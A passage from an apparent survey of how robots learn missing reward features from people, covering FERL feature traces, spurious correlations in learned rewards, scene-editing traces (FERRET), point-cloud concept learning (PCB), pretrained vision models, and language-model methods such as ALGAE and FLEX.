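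Feedback during teaching could make guiding a robot by hand even easier. Bilal, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026) gave people real-time feedback in augmented reality as they demonstrated a task. The feedback shortened the demonstrations, helped more people complete the task and reduced the mental workload they reported. A similar display could show people giving traces where they have already covered the feature well and where the robot still needs examples, but nobody seems to have tested this.

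All these studies measured demonstrations, which make different mental demands from traces. Someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee does a familiar task from beginning to end, while someone who gives a trace has to isolate one aspect of the task. This may be easier, because there is only one thing to attend to, or harder, because people rarely do it. The FERL participants said they found it fairly easy, but they had just had a lesson in it.

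*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes feature traces as purely supplementary feedback, because a robot that has learned a feature still needs other input to find out how much that feature matters. In online FERL, that input comes from the original push at first.

People can also teach features without moving the robot. In *SIRL* (2023), ten people looked at sets of three simulated paths and picked the two most alike, for 100 sets each. The robot learned from all 1,000 answers. The learned representation predicted table height and closeness to the laptop about twice as well as an untrained network did. It also helped the robot learn the preferences of a person whose answers the researchers had left out.

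By comparison, each FERL participant taught a robot separately, using 20 traces to teach the same two features. Traces seem to need much less input from each person, though the two studies measured accuracy differently. With the questions, a household could rely on answers from strangers, and nobody has to show a feature in isolation. Flat screens still caused trouble, because some people found that two paths looked more or less alike depending on the viewing angle.

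## When does the robot learn the wrong feature?

More traces usually made FERL's features more accurate, but an extra trace helps only if it rules out a wrong explanation of the earlier ones. As Ngui and colleagues point out, dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The robot may mistake any of these changes for the feature the person wants to teach.

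### Why a trace fits several features

Suppose a cup stands 15 centimetres to the left of a laptop. The person starts with the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it 40 centimetres to the right. The hand's horizontal distance from the laptop grows from 0 to 40 centimetres, its distance from the cup grows from 15 to 55, and the elbow straightens. All three change steadily, so a network could use any of them to put every pair of states in the right order.

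A trace to the left would rule out the cup, because the hand would approach the cup before moving away from it. But if the laptop never moves, neither traces nor demonstrations can show whether the feature is closeness to the laptop or closeness to that spot on the table.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that fits the teaching data by accident and fails in new situations. A network can rely on one and still do well on test data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) taught a simulated feeding robot its reward from 52,326 comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The learned reward predicted 97.6% of unseen comparisons correctly. But in most of the examples the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it towards the back of the head usually also brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward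 was higher when the spoon moved towards the back of the head, and the robot carried the spoon towards the head and even behind it. It succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

More data of the same kind may not stop a robot from learning the wrong feature. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. When they swapped the colours, the learned reward's accuracy fell from 98% to 54%, little better than guessing. In three other tasks, it fell less, to between 83% and 99%. Training on a second task in which the larger cube was blue raised accuracy only to 60%, and using up to 2,000 comparisons per task added little. When each comparison came with the reason "the cube is larger",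 accuracy was 82%, and it reached 91% with 2,000 comparisons. A program generated all the comparisons and reasons, so people's own reasons might help less.

Both studies concern whole rewards, but FERL trains its features on the same kind of comparison and has the same weakness.

### Limiting the network's inputs

The more numbers the network's input contains, the more likely it is that one of them happens to change along with the feature. Tien and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to reach a target. The true reward did not depend on the joint angles or their speeds, and the arm's performance fell almost linearly as the input included more of these irrelevant numbers.

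Bobu and colleagues ran into the same problem with FERL. Their full description of the state had 97 numbers:

- 7 joint angles
- 21 coordinates for the positions of the joints
- 6 coordinates for the positions of two objects
- 63 numbers for the orientations of the joints, nine for each

Of the network's 97 input numbers, 84 are redundant, because a network could in principle compute them from the other 13, which give the joint angles and object positions. Supplying the positions and orientations directly still made the features much better, since the network did not have to learn the arm's geometry from a few traces. But the redundant inputs also gave it many more ways to fit the traces by accident.

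The researchers therefore cut the state to the 27 coordinates and the nine numbers for the orientation of the robot's hand, 36 numbers in total. This was still too many for some features, so they trained each network on either the positions or the orientation. Cup tilt needs the orientation, and the other five features in their experiments need positions. FERL's main accuracy results, including the figure of four traces for a laptop, come from networks that received only one of the two groups, so they rest on the assumption that the robot already knows which group matters.

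Bobu and colleagues devised a way for a robot to choose automatically between positions and orientation when it does not know which inputs a feature depends on. The robot briefly trains one network on the positions and another on the orientation, using half of the traces. It tests both on the other half, picks the inputs that gave the lower loss, and trains a new network on those inputs with all the traces. This method selected the right inputs about 85% of the time. If errors are independent, a robot that learned five features this way would have a 56% chance of choosing wrongly at least once (1 − 0.85⁵).

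Using all 36 numbers gave higher errors than using the right group, but the increase was serious only for personal distance and the moved laptop. Choosing the group automatically fixed both problems on average, but it made the results more variable, because a feature came out worse than with all 36 numbers whenever the robot chose the wrong group.

Testing on held-out traces can also miss a wrong feature. If the elbow straightens in all ten traces, it straightens in the five that the robot sets aside for testing, so the test cannot reveal that a network relies on the elbow. Tien and colleagues found that error on held-out data did not correlate strongly with the robot's performance, and that better accuracy sometimes went with worse performance. Held-out traces may be good enough for choosing between positions and orientation, but they are weak evidence that the chosen network has learned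 the right feature.

Even the right group of inputs can include coordinates that the feature doesn't need. FERL learned the finer detail of the feature for the space between two objects only when the researchers cut the input from 27 coordinates to the nine for the hand and the two objects. The evidence is a visual comparison of plots for one feature, and the researchers had to know which nine coordinates to keep. They suggest asking the person which inputs matter, which is easy when the choice is between position and orientation but harder when it involves individual joints.

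A language model might answer such questions instead. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, described a scene with 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the robot's hand, a table, a laptop and a person. GPT-4o read an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marked which numbers were relevant. The robot could then delete the rest, but a single wrong mark would remove information it needed. The researchers instead added a penalty to the training loss:

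L_mask = Σ |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

The sum runs over the numbers *j* that the language model marked as irrelevant. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is *s* with random noise in number *j*, and r is the learned reward. The penalty is zero if the noise does not change the reward. A network can still use a wrongly marked number if doing so improves its fit to the demonstrations enough to outweigh the penalty.

This method performed up to 15% better than earlier ways of learning rewards from demonstrations and language, and used up to 4.7 times less data. FERL's choice between positions and orientation is a form of deletion, which helps explain why a wrong choice does so much harm. A similar penalty might reduce that harm, but the experiments covered only rewards learned from demonstrations, not features learned from traces.

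### Checking whether an object has moved

If the robot has learned to avoid a spot on the table instead of the laptop, its feature stops working when someone moves the laptop. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position, but no known feature explains the push, so β̂ is low. Under FERL, the person would then have to give a new set of traces, although the robot already has a laptop feature that applies to the wrong place. If this happened every time an object moved, the feature list would keep growing and spurious correlations would become more likely.

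In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) propose that the robot first check whether an old feature would explain the push if the feature had moved with the object. In their example, a robot learned a feature while a vase stood on top of a laptop. If someone later moves the laptop but not the vase, the feature could belong to either object. A push near the laptop's new position can show which one.

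Let Δ be the shift that would take the laptop from its new position back to its old one. After a push with a low β̂, the robot does the following:

1. It shifts both its planned path and the path that the person pushed it towards by Δ, so that they pass the laptop's old position in the same way as they really pass the new one.
2. For each known feature, it calculates how much the feature's total differs between the two shifted paths.
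3. It finds the smallest push that would have produced this difference, and uses it in the formula for β̂ to calculate a new confidence for the feature.
4. If the new confidence is high for some feature, the robot concludes that the feature belongs to the laptop and moves it to the laptop's new position.
5. If the new confidence is low for every feature, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person to teach it.

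The feature depends on the positions of all the joints as well as the hand. To move the feature, the robot shifts the hand by Δ, keeps the base of the arm fixed, and calculates positions for the joints in between. It then uses the original push to update the feature's weight and continues the task.

Lourenço and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated seven-joint arm with a laptop, a vase and one feature for each. They moved the laptop, and a person used a cursor to push the arm away from the laptop's new position. Both features totaled zero along the robot's own path and the pushed one, so neither could explain the push. When the robot shifted both paths, the laptop feature totaled 20.13 along the robot's own path and 18.6 along the pushed one, while the vase feature still totaled zero along both.

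For the vase feature, the smallest push with the same effect was therefore no push at all. If the real push had a squared effort of 4.0, on the scale of the earlier examples, the confidence for this feature would be 1/4.0 = 0.25. For the laptop feature, the smallest push was equal to the real one, so the difference in the formula was close to zero and the confidence was very high. The robot correctly updated the laptop feature and left the vase feature unchanged.

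The same check could work for objects the robot has never seen. If a phone appears on the table, the robot can test whether its laptop feature would explain a push near the phone. If so, it copies the feature for the phone and keeps the original for the laptop.

This is a single worked example, so it doesn't show how often the diagnosis would be right. The method assumes that each push concerns one feature, and someone has to choose the threshold between low and high confidence. The method would also have trouble if the laptop and the vase had moved together, since the same shift would fit both. If the person cares about both objects and only the laptop has moved, moving a shared feature would leave the vase unprotected until the person pushed again. Lourenço and colleagues leave for future work the case in which the robot learned the feature wrongly because it had too little data.

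### Moving the objects instead of the robot

The diagnosis repairs a feature after it has failed. Ngui and colleagues try to prevent the mistake during teaching with a method called FERRET (Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces). The robot repeats the same motion, and the person moves objects in a virtual scene until they find the motion acceptable. To teach the laptop feature, for example, they slide the laptop out from under the arm's path. The arm's posture, speed, path length and distance from the cup stay the same, so none of these can explain why the motion became acceptable.

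Editing the scene also lets people express preferences they could not show by moving the arm. For example, moving the arm alone does not change the distance between a cup on the table and a laptop, so it cannot show that a person wants them kept apart. In a virtual scene, the person can also swap an empty cup for a full one to show that its contents matter. People still need to move the robot to teach preferences about its motion, such as its speed or posture.

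An edit shows which object matters but may not show why. Sliding the laptop away from the arm may also move it farther from the cup or closer to the edge of the table. As with ordinary traces, the person would have to move the laptop in several directions to rule out the cup and the table edge as explanations.

#### Two ways to describe the scene

To learn from both kinds of trace, the network needs an input in which moving the laptop is equivalent to moving the arm. FERRET's relational model describes each object by its type, its position relative to the robot's hand, the distances from the hand to its centre and to the outline of its base, and properties such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. The description also includes the properties of whatever the robot is carrying. Because the positions are relative, moving the laptop 20 centimetres to the left changes its description in the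 same way as moving the hand 20 centimetres to the right.

One small network, g, gives each object a score based on its description r_o. The model then combines the scores:

φ = softplus(T · log Σ exp(g(r_o) / T))

The sum runs over all the objects, and T is a constant that Ngui and colleagues set to 0.5. The logarithm of the sum smoothly approximates the highest score. With scores of 3 for the laptop and 0 for the cup, the result is 3.001, so the cup barely changes it. The softplus function keeps the output positive, and the model then rescales it to between 0 and 1, as FERL does. The formula works for any number of objects in any order.

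The graph model has less structure built in by its designers. It represents the scene as a network with one point for the hand, one for the centre of each object, and eight for each object's corners. Links between the points carry their relative positions and distances. In each round of calculation, the model updates every point by combining information from the points linked to it, and it computes the feature from the result at the hand. Because the object centres are also linked to one another, the model can represent arrangements such as an open cup next to a laptop. The relational model scores each object separately, so it cannot represent such arrangements.

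Ngui and colleagues tested two versions, Graph and SoftGraph. Graph uses two rounds and scales all relative positions by the same fixed amount, so large or distant objects can dominate. For instance, Graph might use the table as a substitute for absolute position. SoftGraph uses one round and divides each relative position by its own length plus a constant, so no input can exceed 1, but the signal is weaker.

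#### Three tests

In the simplest test, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop. All the models learned this from traces that moved the arm. When the traces moved the laptop instead, only the relational model learned much the same feature as it had from the arm traces. Both graph models marked far too wide an area as close to the laptop. FERL's original network learned only small regions of higher values directly above the laptop. Ngui and colleagues attribute this to a lack of information about the scene in the network's input.

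The second test placed a cup that the robot did not need to avoid next to the laptop, then moved the laptop after teaching. When the arm moved in the traces, every model wrongly learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood. Even the relational model made this mistake, although its input identified the laptop. A better description of the scene was therefore not enough without traces that separated the two objects. When the laptop moved in the traces, the relational model learned a feature close to the correct one. The graph models again marked too wide an area, and FERL's network did not connect the feature with the laptop at all.

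In the third test, with the open and closed cups, the graph models did better than the relational model. Ngui and colleagues suggest that graph models may be better at learning how a feature depends on an object's properties.

The relational model's designers also helped it succeed in the second test, partly by supplying the distance to each object's outline, which is already close to the feature the robot had to learn, and partly by entering the objects' types and properties by hand. A household robot would have to recognise these types and properties itself, and a property missing from the list would cause the same problem as a missing feature. Ngui and colleagues gave all the traces themselves, so it is unclear whether other people would realise that they should move the laptop instead of the arm, or would move it in enough different ways.

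### Features that are hard to trace

Some features are hard to teach even with carefully chosen traces. Someone who wants the robot to make them feel comfortable may not know what to show it. They might move the arm farther away, lower it, or turn a knife to point elsewhere, and each of these would teach a different feature. FERL would still learn a feature, because training always returns the function that best fits the traces. If comfort depends on something outside the robot's input, such as its speed, the network can only learn a substitute that happens to correlate with it. Tien and colleagues found that hiding relevant information from the network made this kind of error worse.

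When the feature is a sharp limit, such as a line on the table that the arm must not cross, the ordering loss pushes apart values that should be equal. If a trace has 16 states on the forbidden side and 15 on the allowed side, 225 of its 465 pairs contain two states from the same side, and the robot learns a slope instead of the step the person wanted. The "no preference" traces that FERRET uses for the closed cup might help, since the person could give some on each side of the line, but Ngui and colleagues did not test this.

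Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot start new traces where several trained networks disagree, which could resolve some ambiguities. In the laptop example, one network might rely on the hand's position and another on the bend of the elbow. They would agree along the original traces but disagree about a state where the elbow is bent and the hand is far from the laptop. A trace from there would show which network was wrong.

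This would not catch a mistake that all the networks share. If the laptop never moved during teaching, they might all learn to avoid the same spot on the table and give matching outputs in every state the robot checked. The robot would have to consider scenes with the laptop elsewhere and ask the person to move it to expose the error. Choosing better starting states also does not help someone who cannot say what comfort consists of. Bobu and colleagues think combining traces with other structured input may work better for features this complex.

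## How can a feature be learned from depth-camera data with few human labels?

A robot can compute how close it is to a laptop only if it knows where the laptop is. FERL and the relational model that Ngui and colleagues built both start from known object positions. A robot in a kitchen instead has a depth camera, which measures the distance to the visible surface at each pixel. The robot uses these measurements to build a point cloud, a set of points in space that lie on those surfaces.

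Software can estimate an object's pose (its position and orientation) from a point cloud, but it works poorly on unfamiliar or partly hidden objects. A neural network can instead learn a feature directly from the points, but it needs thousands of labelled examples because the points from a single mug change whenever the mug turns, the camera moves or something blocks the view.

*Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) presents Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping (PCB), a method that needs far fewer labels from the person. A perceptual concept is a feature that the robot computes from sensor data. Its value, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly a scene has some property, such as a mug being upright or near a can.

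### A small network that labels data for a larger one

A simulator stores the exact pose and size of every object in a scene. Researchers call this privileged information, because the robot has it during training but not when it works in the real world. PCB uses it in two stages:

1. The person answers questions about simulated scenes, such as whether the mug is near the can. The robot trains a small network on the answers, with the objects' poses and bounding boxes (the boxes that enclose them) as input.
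2. The simulator generates 80,000 random scenes with different objects, poses and camera positions. The small network labels them all, and a larger network called PointNet learns to predict the labels from the point clouds that a camera would record.

In the real world, the robot uses only PointNet.

This works because a label belongs to the scene, whichever way the robot perceives it. Let *s* be the full state of a simulated scene, o_l its poses and bounding boxes, and o_h its point cloud. If φ* is the concept the person has in mind, the two networks should satisfy

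φ*(s) = φ_l(o_l) = φ_h(o_h)

A mug 10 centimetres from a can is near it whether the robot reads the distance from the simulator or calculates it from two clusters of points from a depth camera.

The equation holds only if both inputs contain enough information. If a cereal box hides most of the mug, the point cloud may not show whether the mug is upright, and PointNet's output would then be unreliable. Poses and bounding boxes do not show whether the mug is full, so the small network could not learn that feature.

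The poses contain some information about what objects are for, because Bobu and colleagues took their objects from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, and rotated them so that similar objects had the same orientation. The small network can therefore detect whether a mug is upright from the angle of its vertical axis, without any data on the mug's shape. PointNet needs many more examples because it has to identify from the points which end is the opening, for many kinds of object and from many viewpoints.

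### What the robot asks

The simplest question the robot can ask is a label query, in which it creates a scene and the person says whether the concept applies. The person answers only yes or no because people may struggle to put a number on a concept. The trained network still gives values between 0 and 1, but the person never gives it comparisons, such as 10 centimetres being nearer than 20, which a feature trace does provide.

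In a demonstration query, the robot chooses the objects and the person arranges them in the simulator, then labels the result. This takes longer, but the person can make sure the robot gets enough examples of both kinds.

With a feature query, the robot asks about the concept itself. Bobu and colleagues used three such questions: whether the concept concerns a single object, whether it depends on the objects' absolute or relative poses, and whether their sizes matter. The answers let the robot remove inputs from the small network. For "upright", for example, it can ignore the second object. This made learning considerably faster for all nine concepts tested.

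For label queries, the robot also has to decide which scenes to show. Random scenes are often a poor choice, because two objects placed at random are rarely one above the other. For seven of the nine concepts, there were on average only 0.08 positive scenes for every negative one, or about 7 in 100. PCB therefore mixes three strategies:

- Random: generate any scene, to explore new possibilities.
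- Confusion: search for a scene to which the small network gives a value close to 0.5, because it cannot tell whether the concept applies.
- Augment: take an earlier scene with the rarer label and change it slightly.

The robot asks for 100 labels at a time and retrains the small network before choosing the next 100. Retraining PointNet this often would take too long to be practical. The choice of scenes mattered most for concepts with few positive examples. A random mix of the first two strategies gave the most consistent benefit, and adding the third helped further, especially when the robot had few labels.

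### Results on nine spatial concepts

Each concept describes an object that the robot can move, usually in relation to a stationary one. Three depend only on where the objects are and how large they are:

- Above: the movable object is roughly overhead.
- Above, by outline: the two bounding boxes overlap when seen from overhead.
- Near: the objects are within 30 centimetres of each other.

The other six also depend on how an object is oriented:

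- Upright: the movable object stands the right way up.
- Horizontally aligned: the objects point the same way, like a knife and fork.
- Vertically aligned: the objects' vertical axes are parallel.
- Forward: the movable object is on the side that the stationary one faces.
- Front: as above, but within 45 degrees of straight ahead.
- Top: the movable object is beyond the stationary one's top end, such as the lid of a kettle.

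Bobu and colleagues wrote a formula for each concept and used it to simulate the person's answers. They tested the point-cloud networks on 20,000 new scenes, half of them positive, so guessing would score 50%. In most cases, PCB with feature queries and well-chosen label queries classified at least 80% of the scenes correctly after 500 labels.

For comparison, they trained PointNet directly on the simulated person's answers. It eventually reached about 70% on the first three concepts but did no better than guessing on the six that involve orientation. Training it on the scenes PCB had chosen brought it closer to PCB on the first three concepts but was not enough on the other six. Part of PCB's advantage on the first three therefore came from asking better questions.

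A second test measured whether the robot could use a concept to place an object. In each of 1,000 scenes where the concept did not apply, the robot searched for a new pose of the movable object that maximised the learned value. Judged by the formulas, PCB succeeded more than half the time for most concepts, while several of the networks trained without it barely exceeded 10%. This is harder than classifying scenes because the search finds whichever pose the network scores highest, even if that score is wrong. A household robot with a success rate just above 50% would still misplace many objects.

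### Wrong answers

The researchers also reversed some of the simulated answers at random to imitate human mistakes. The small network still performed reasonably well when 1% to 10% of the labels were wrong, but its accuracy fell severely at 25%. They did not repeat the test with PointNet.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that random errors may be a poor model of human ones. People are more likely to hesitate over borderline scenes, which the confusion strategy is designed to find. Someone might also misunderstand the question in the same way each time. The small network would learn that mistake and repeat it throughout the 80,000 labels, and generating more scenes would not correct it. If the network labelled 80% of the scenes correctly, 16,000 labels would be wrong.

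### How long the teaching takes

An expert user needed 2 minutes to label 100 scenes and 10 minutes to give 100 demonstrations. At that labelling speed, 500 labels take 10 minutes, and labelling all 80,000 scenes by hand would take almost 27 hours.

When the robot also used feature queries, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 to 300 demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations might therefore be a quicker way to teach than labels, even though each one takes longer. Their timings make this doubtful, because 200 to 300 demonstrations take 20 to 30 minutes and the 500 labels take 10. PCB's point-cloud networks reached 80% accuracy after 200 demonstrations. Demonstrations would save time only if fewer than 100 of them taught the robot as much as the 500 labels.

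The suggestion is more plausible if the alternative is random labels, as it was in the researchers' comparison at that point. If a rare concept needed 1,000 random labels, a person would take 20 minutes to provide them, as long as for 200 demonstrations.

A few demonstrations could still be a good way to begin. A person can create ten positive scenes in about a minute, whereas finding ten among random scenes would take about 135 labels, or nearly three minutes, for a typical rare concept. Bobu and colleagues propose starting with demonstrations and then using label queries as future work. These times are based on an expert's speed and exclude the time the robot needs to retrain between batches.

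### From the simulator to a real arm

Bobu and colleagues also tried the learned concepts on a seven-joint Franka Panda arm with a depth camera. A user chose a concept and two objects, and the robot separated the objects in the point cloud, searched for a suitable pose, and picked up and moved one of them. It found good poses for objects it had not seen in training, although the researchers give no success rate. The method could fail when large parts of an object were hidden. Objects sometimes collided because the search considered only the concept, not whether the objects would overlap.

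No real person taught any of the nine concepts in the accuracy experiments, so it is unknown whether newcomers would label as quickly or as consistently as the method needs. Some related evidence comes from the user study in *CIVIL* (2025), where participants used a joystick to show a robot how to put a cup under a coffee machine. In one of two rounds, they also attached markers to the important objects and described the task in words. The robot performed significantly better with these additions than with demonstrations alone. People can evidently show a robot which objects matter, but this is easier than teaching it a new relation between them.

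PCB also needs a simulator with suitable 3D models, and the privileged information has to include every property that matters to the person. Adding properties makes the small network's task harder, so it may need more labels. Unlike FERL, PCB cannot detect that a concept is missing, so the person has to notice the gap and decide to teach the robot.

### Starting from pretrained vision models

PointNet has to learn what a mug looks like from the simulated scenes. More recent methods often start with a vision model already trained on a huge collection of images. They leave this model unchanged and train only a small network on its output, which can remove the need for a simulator.

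*Cleanly-DINO* (Röfer, Shekarriz and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to teach a robot to tell dirty surfaces from clean ones, using videos of people cleaning. The method is meant to need no more than five demonstrations. A pretrained model, DINOv2, divides each image into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. The method compares the first and last frames of a video and treats the patches that changed most as dirty at the start and clean at the end. It then learns a shorter list of numbers for each patch, in which dirty and clean patches are far apart, and rates new patches by where they fall between the two. Like FERL, it assumes that the feature changes in only one direction during an example. Nobody has to label individual patches, but the method needs an outline of the surface being cleaned.

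On videos not used in training, the method ranked a clean patch above a dirty one about 76% of the time, compared with 70% to 72% for DINOv2's own descriptions, though the margins of error overlap. A robot then used the method to find and wipe up sauce stains on tables and tablecloths that were not in the training videos. People rated the robot's results from photographs at an average of 3.64 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for human wipers. On a dark floral tablecloth, however, the method marked the whole table as dirty. One demonstration of the intended task improved accuracy more than any amount of video from other cleaning tasks, so the person may still have to teach the robot about an unusual tablecloth.

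A robot can also learn a spatial relation from very few examples if it already knows similar ones. In *Predicate Hierarchies Improve Few-Shot State Classification*, Jin, Hsu and Wu (2025) trained a network on simulated images with 200 examples of each known relation or object state. A language model identified connections between these, for instance that "on the right of" is a special case of "next to". With five examples of each new relation or state, the network reached 86% accuracy in one simulator and 81% in another. On real photographs, with two examples of each, it reached only 69%. GPT-4V, a general model for images and text, did equally well without any examples.

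Other methods get their labels from the robot's actions. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose how each action should change a yes-or-no property. For example, picking up a towel should change whether the robot's hand is empty, while pushing a box should not. A small network on top of a pretrained vision model then learns to give answers that fit these changes. If the network cannot do this, the language model receives its error score and proposes something else. About 20 demonstrations were enough for a table-cleaning task, and nobody labelled the state of the table.

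*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained model even for the classification. The model generates properties such as "no objects on top of the table" from fewer than 15 demonstrations, then classifies each one as true or false from camera images. A real four-legged robot with an arm used the resulting properties to plan two long tasks in new surroundings.

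Both methods keep the properties that help the robot plan, such as whether its hand is empty, since it needs an empty hand to pick something up. A person's wish to have the mug near the can does not affect which actions are possible, so these methods are unlikely to discover it. PCB can learn it because the person chooses what to teach.

Pretrained models can also pick up accidental patterns when examples are scarce. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language*, found that a classifier built on the vision model CLIP confused the state of a tap with the position of a kettle. For their real robot, they instead trained a network from scratch on point clouds of the relevant objects. When they tried GPT-4o as the classifier, it was better at judging whether drawers and doors were open than at more complex spatial relations, and the robot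 failed every test in a task that involved boiling water.

In *EmbodimentSemantic*, Jaber, Refinath and colleagues (2026) found that newer models still had trouble with exact spatial relations. Like PCB, they used a simulator's privileged information to produce labels, which they used to check ten models' descriptions of where objects were. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.57 out of 1 with a fixed camera and 0.38 with one on the robot's wrist. It usually named the right kinds of relation but often assigned them to the wrong objects. Some of these errors may come from the test, because the images were only 128 pixels wide and the labels defined "left" and "in front" by the simulator's axes instead of the camera's view.

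Even a model that recognises objects well may group them differently from the person teaching the robot. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who teaches a robot to pack a paintbrush for an art class. Given new objects, a robot that relies on visual similarity may pack a dish scrubber because it looks like a paintbrush, and leave the modelling clay behind.

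## Can a person name the missing feature in words instead?

When a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the robot has to work out which feature they have in mind. If they say "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", they name the object to avoid and give the reason. Saying this takes a few seconds, whereas FERL needs several guided movements to learn the same feature.

A robot needs code to compute a feature that a person describes in a sentence. A language model can write that code if it has a description of the objects in the scene. Language models have also learned from a lot of human writing, so they can often infer why someone would want to keep coffee away from a laptop.

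### ALGAE: a language model looks for the feature

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, leave even the naming to a language model. Their method, ALGAE, starts with a few demonstrations and an incomplete list of features:

1. The robot fits the weights of its features to the demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL and plans its best path.
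2. It compares this path with a demonstration, and stops if the two are close enough.
3. Otherwise, a language model receives both paths, a description of the task and scene, and the list of known features. It proposes the one new feature that best explains what the demonstration did better.
4. The model writes code to compute the feature, and the robot adds it to the list.
5. The robot goes back to step 1.

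Suppose the robot's only feature is distance from the goal. It plans a straight path over the laptop, while the person's demonstration curves around the laptop. The model, GPT-4o, receives both paths as lists of numbers and may return "distance from the laptop" as the missing feature. With this feature, the robot can learn a weight that makes its path curve too. If the cup still tilts too much, the next round can add a feature for tilt.

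Peng and colleagues removed one feature at a time in three 5 × 5 grid worlds and in a simulation of a seven-joint arm carrying coffee. After learning, the robot had to reach new goals. The table gives the true reward of the robot's paths, from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. In two of the comparisons, GPT-4o received the descriptions but no paths. It proposed all the features at once in one comparison, and both the features and their weights in the other.

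| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model proposes features | Model proposes features and weights | Learning from the raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove (grid) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Lava (grid) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Water (grid) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Laptop (arm) | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Table height (arm) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
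| Cup orientation (arm) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Person (arm) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Learning from the raw state did about as well as choosing a path at random. Without the paths, GPT-4o tended to propose many irrelevant features. Peng and colleagues describe ALGAE as better on every feature, but for distance from the person it did no better than the model that also proposed the weights. Both scored 0.53 on that feature when the researchers moved the relevant object instead of the goal, while ALGAE scored 0.93 for the laptop. In separate tests with two features missing, ALGAE's reward improved with each round.

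The researchers also tried ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Its three tasks were to approach a watering can, water a plant and carry a wet rag past a textbook. A person demonstrated each task three times by remote control, and the robot identified the objects with its cameras. ALGAE outperformed the model that proposed features and weights by more than it had in simulation. In the cluttered room, that model's features included the robot's position relative to every object.

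### Does ALGAE need only demonstrations?

Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE can recognise missing features and define them "without any human input". This is a fair description of steps 3 and 4, but not of step 2. In the simulations, the robot stops when

‖Φ\*(τ_robot) − Φ\*(τ_person)‖ < ε

Here Φ\* contains the totals of all the true features, including the missing one, and ε is a threshold. The test for whether a feature is missing therefore already uses that feature.

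A household robot would not have Φ\*. It could compare the raw paths, but two paths may differ in ways the person does not mind. It could also re-estimate β after each new feature, as Bobu and colleagues suggested for FERL. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and say the person would ideally judge whether the robot now does what they want. That judgment would take little work, but it is still human input.

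The prompts also help the model. For the arm, GPT-4o is told that the cup is fragile and might slip, and that the arm's position and orientation may affect the task. The scene description mentions only a person, a laptop and the tabletop. Together, these details hint at all four features that the researchers removed. The high score for the laptop therefore shows that GPT-4o could pick the right explanation from a short list, which is easier than finding it in a crowded kitchen.

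### FLEX: editing the list with a sentence

ALGAE can only add features, so a wrong or overly narrow one stays on the robot's feature list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which lets the person correct the robot in words and edits the list with three operations: ADD, GENERALIZE and MASK. FLEX uses the verbal correction only to decide which features the robot should have, and learns their weights from demonstrations.

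Suppose the robot has a feature for cup tilt and, because of an earlier misunderstanding, one for closeness to a bowl. The person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

ADD prompts a language model to check whether the existing features cover everything that matters in the instruction and the correction. If they do, the model outputs that no new feature is necessary. This check serves the same purpose as comparing β with a threshold, but it is based on the model's judgement of the words instead of on the effort behind a push. Here neither feature covers the laptop, so the model proposes a feature for distance from the laptop and writes the code for it.

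In GENERALIZE, the model first infers the intent behind the correction, which might be to protect electronic devices from liquid. It then broadens any features that are too narrow for this intent, using only properties listed in the simulator. The laptop's listed properties are "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic". "Metal" would also cover a phone, but it would make the robot avoid forks as well. "Electronic" fits the intent, so the laptop feature becomes distance from electronic objects.

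In MASK, the model decides, one feature at a time, whether the robot needs that feature to compute the reward. The model should keep tilt and the new electronics feature and remove the bowl. The researchers got more consistent answers this way than by asking about all the features at once.

The operations run in the order ADD, GENERALIZE, MASK because each works on the results of the one before. If GENERALIZE ran before ADD, the new laptop feature would stay narrow until the next correction. If MASK ran before GENERALIZE, it might delete an existing phone feature as irrelevant to a sentence about a laptop before GENERALIZE could broaden it to cover both. Other orders would need repeated passes to reach a consistent list.

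### Seven navigation scenarios

The researchers tested whether a robot needs all three operations by building seven scenarios on a 9 × 9 grid, one for each combination of operations. In the kitchen version, the robot had to avoid hot appliances and ignore a fridge, and the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." A second version replaced the appliances with dangerous terrain.

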